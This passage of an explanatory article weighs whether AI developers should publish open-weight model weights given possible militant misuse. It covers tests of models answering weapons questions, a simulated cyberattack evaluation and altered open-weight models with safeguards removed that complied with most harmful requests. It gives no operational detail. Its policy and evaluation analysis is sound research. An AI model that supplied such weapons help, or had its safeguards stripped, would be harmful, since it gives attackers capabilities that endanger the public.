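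Hadley describes how to test for this, though the test compares models with the web rather than with each other. Tech Against Terrorism had software agents run equivalent web searches, collected what a competent person would find in a similar time, and graded how much more the model provided. By this measure, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public sources. If 15 models already give such answers, a sixteenth with the same knowledge may add very little.

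The risk added by releasing a model's weights depends on what attackers can already download. According to Hadley, before Kimi K3's weights were public, British and American government testers gave it a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps. K3 completed 17 steps on average, and the best American models completed 28.5. Moonshot AI published K3's weights on July 27, 2026. Since then, publishing another model at K3's level would have given attackers little they could not already download, but publishing one that completed 28 steps could have given them considerably more.

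The added harm from releasing a model's weights also depends on how soon another developer would release an equivalent. If open-weight models kept trailing the best closed ones by only a few months, a company that published its best closed model today would mostly let militants download a model that capable a few months sooner. The added harm would be whatever they did with it in those months. If nobody else would publish an equivalent, the added danger would last until defenders adapted.

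A developer's estimate of marginal risk can mislead a government. Suppose five companies can each build the same dangerous model, and each expects the other four to publish. Each could truthfully say that its own release would change almost nothing, yet militants would have no such model if all five held back. A government that could influence all five should therefore compare the risk if all of them publish with the risk if none do. The same problem arises over time if each developer publishes a model only slightly more dangerous than the last one released.

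### The case for withholding weights

Suppose a developer has a model that can guide a beginner past an obstacle that now stops most attackers, and no published model can do the same. If the developer keeps the weights and sells access, it can refuse dangerous requests, look for suspicious customers and correct its mistakes. If it publishes the weights, any group with a few servers can use the model permanently, without refusals or monitoring.

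Because militant groups can't train such a model themselves, withholding its weights does more than delay them briefly. They would have to wait for another developer to release a similar model, for someone to steal the weights, or for training costs to fall sharply. If a group could train an equivalent, withholding might still help, since the project would use up money, take time and expose its members to the police, but the benefit would be smaller.

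Uncertainty is another reason to wait, because a developer cannot recall published weights if its tests missed something. If the danger turns out to be small, it can still publish them next year. But waiting also delays every benefit of the release, and the delay could go on indefinitely because a developer can always find something else to test.

The most disputed premise is that the model would add a serious ability. Aum Shinrikyo's biological program gives reason to doubt this, because a chatbot cannot supply the hands-on skill that Seiichi Endo lacked. But he might have learned from one that he should test his product first. CSIS says recent assessments suggest that advanced models increasingly outperform trained experts at narrow tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory procedures. Hadley told DW that finding a manual is quite different from having a "bomb-making coach". Troubleshooting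 and coaching from a model could replace some of the help a beginner would otherwise need from an experienced colleague.

The case for withholding weights is weaker for translation and propaganda, the main things militants now use AI for. Existing models already do both well, and nobody can recall the published ones. Withholding a slightly better translator would inconvenience many ordinary users and hardly any militants.

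### The case for publishing weights

Supporters of release can argue that another developer will soon publish a similar model. After K3 appeared, Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion weights, and promised to publish it. Alibaba's own tests ranked it second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to WVU (2026), a research newsletter from West Virginia University. American restrictions would not bind Alibaba or Moonshot AI, and an American company that withheld its weights might lose customers to them without keeping similar models from militants.

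This is the strongest argument for publishing a model that is no better than its open-weight rivals. It is weaker for a model well ahead of them. It also depends on what the few companies that can afford to train such a model decide. They or their governments could decide differently, although rivalry between the United States and China makes an agreement difficult.

Commercial chatbots can already be misused, as the GAO test and the Boko Haram interviews show. Tech Against Terrorism also concluded that being open or closed did not separate the safer models from the less safe ones in its results. The safest models included Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi. However, only four of the 27 models were closed, too few for a good comparison.

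Publishing weights may add risk even though militant groups can already misuse chatbots. Two altered open-weight models in the test complied with 89 and 100 percent of the requests, far above the rate for all the models together. These rates don't measure how useful the answers were, since a weak model may answer every request badly. But the publisher of an open-weight model cannot correct a failure for every user at once, as a company can with its own chatbot.

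The limited value of advice is also a reason to release weights. If a group's main obstacles are materials, practice and discipline, a better model will not remove them. A free model would not necessarily have changed al-Qaeda's preference for simpler attacks either. This argument works well for a model that mostly repeats what a group could read elsewhere, but it weakens as models get better at diagnosing mistakes and carrying out tasks themselves, particularly in cyberattacks, which need no laboratory.

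Releasing weights also helps defenders, many of whom are no more able to train a large model than militants are. A hospital, a small country's police force or a charity that monitors extremists may need to run a model on its own computers to keep sensitive data there. Hadley, despite his warnings, calls open models among the most valuable developments in the field because with them, institutions that will never build a frontier lab can run capable systems under their own country's laws. Researchers also need access to weights to study how well safeguards survive tampering.

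Defenders' benefits, like militants' gains, should be measured against what they could do with existing models. A hospital that could use a closed model under a suitable contract, or an open one released last year, may gain little from a new release. Defenders may also take months to approve and install new software, while an attacker can start the day the weights appear. But there are far more defenders, so a small benefit to each could outweigh a small advantage to a few militants.

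### Why the inability to train does not settle the matter

Both supporters and opponents of releasing weights can accept that militant groups cannot train a large model. Those who want to withhold a model's weights also have to show that the model would give a group a serious new ability and that the group could not soon get that ability elsewhere. Supporters of release need to refute only one of these claims, or they can accept both and argue that the benefits to everyone else outweigh the harm.

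The effect of releasing a model's weights therefore depends partly on which models are already available, even when no militant group could train the model itself. If a model is about as capable as K3, withholding it achieves little, because K3 is already available. But publishing the first model that can reliably guide beginners through a dangerous task could do a great deal of harm.

Militant groups' inability to train a large model rebuts the argument that withholding weights is futile because they would build their own. They could still download an equivalent model if another developer published one, but the prediction that they will would be more convincing if its supporters named the developer and said when they expected the release.

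Developers also have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. They can delay releasing the weights while they sell access and watch for misuse, or share them only with vetted researchers, though the LLaMA leak shows how quickly that can fail. Hadley wants developers to try to remove their own safeguards before publishing a model and to report the results. If the safeguards are easy to remove and the model is very capable, he thinks a controlled release or none may be appropriate. He knows of no major open-weight release that has included such a test.

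Hadley also wants the companies that host open-weight models to check customers who run versions without safeguards at scale. This could help with the largest models, because most groups would have to rent servers to run them. It wouldn't stop anyone from running a smaller model on a laptop, so it becomes less useful as small models improve.
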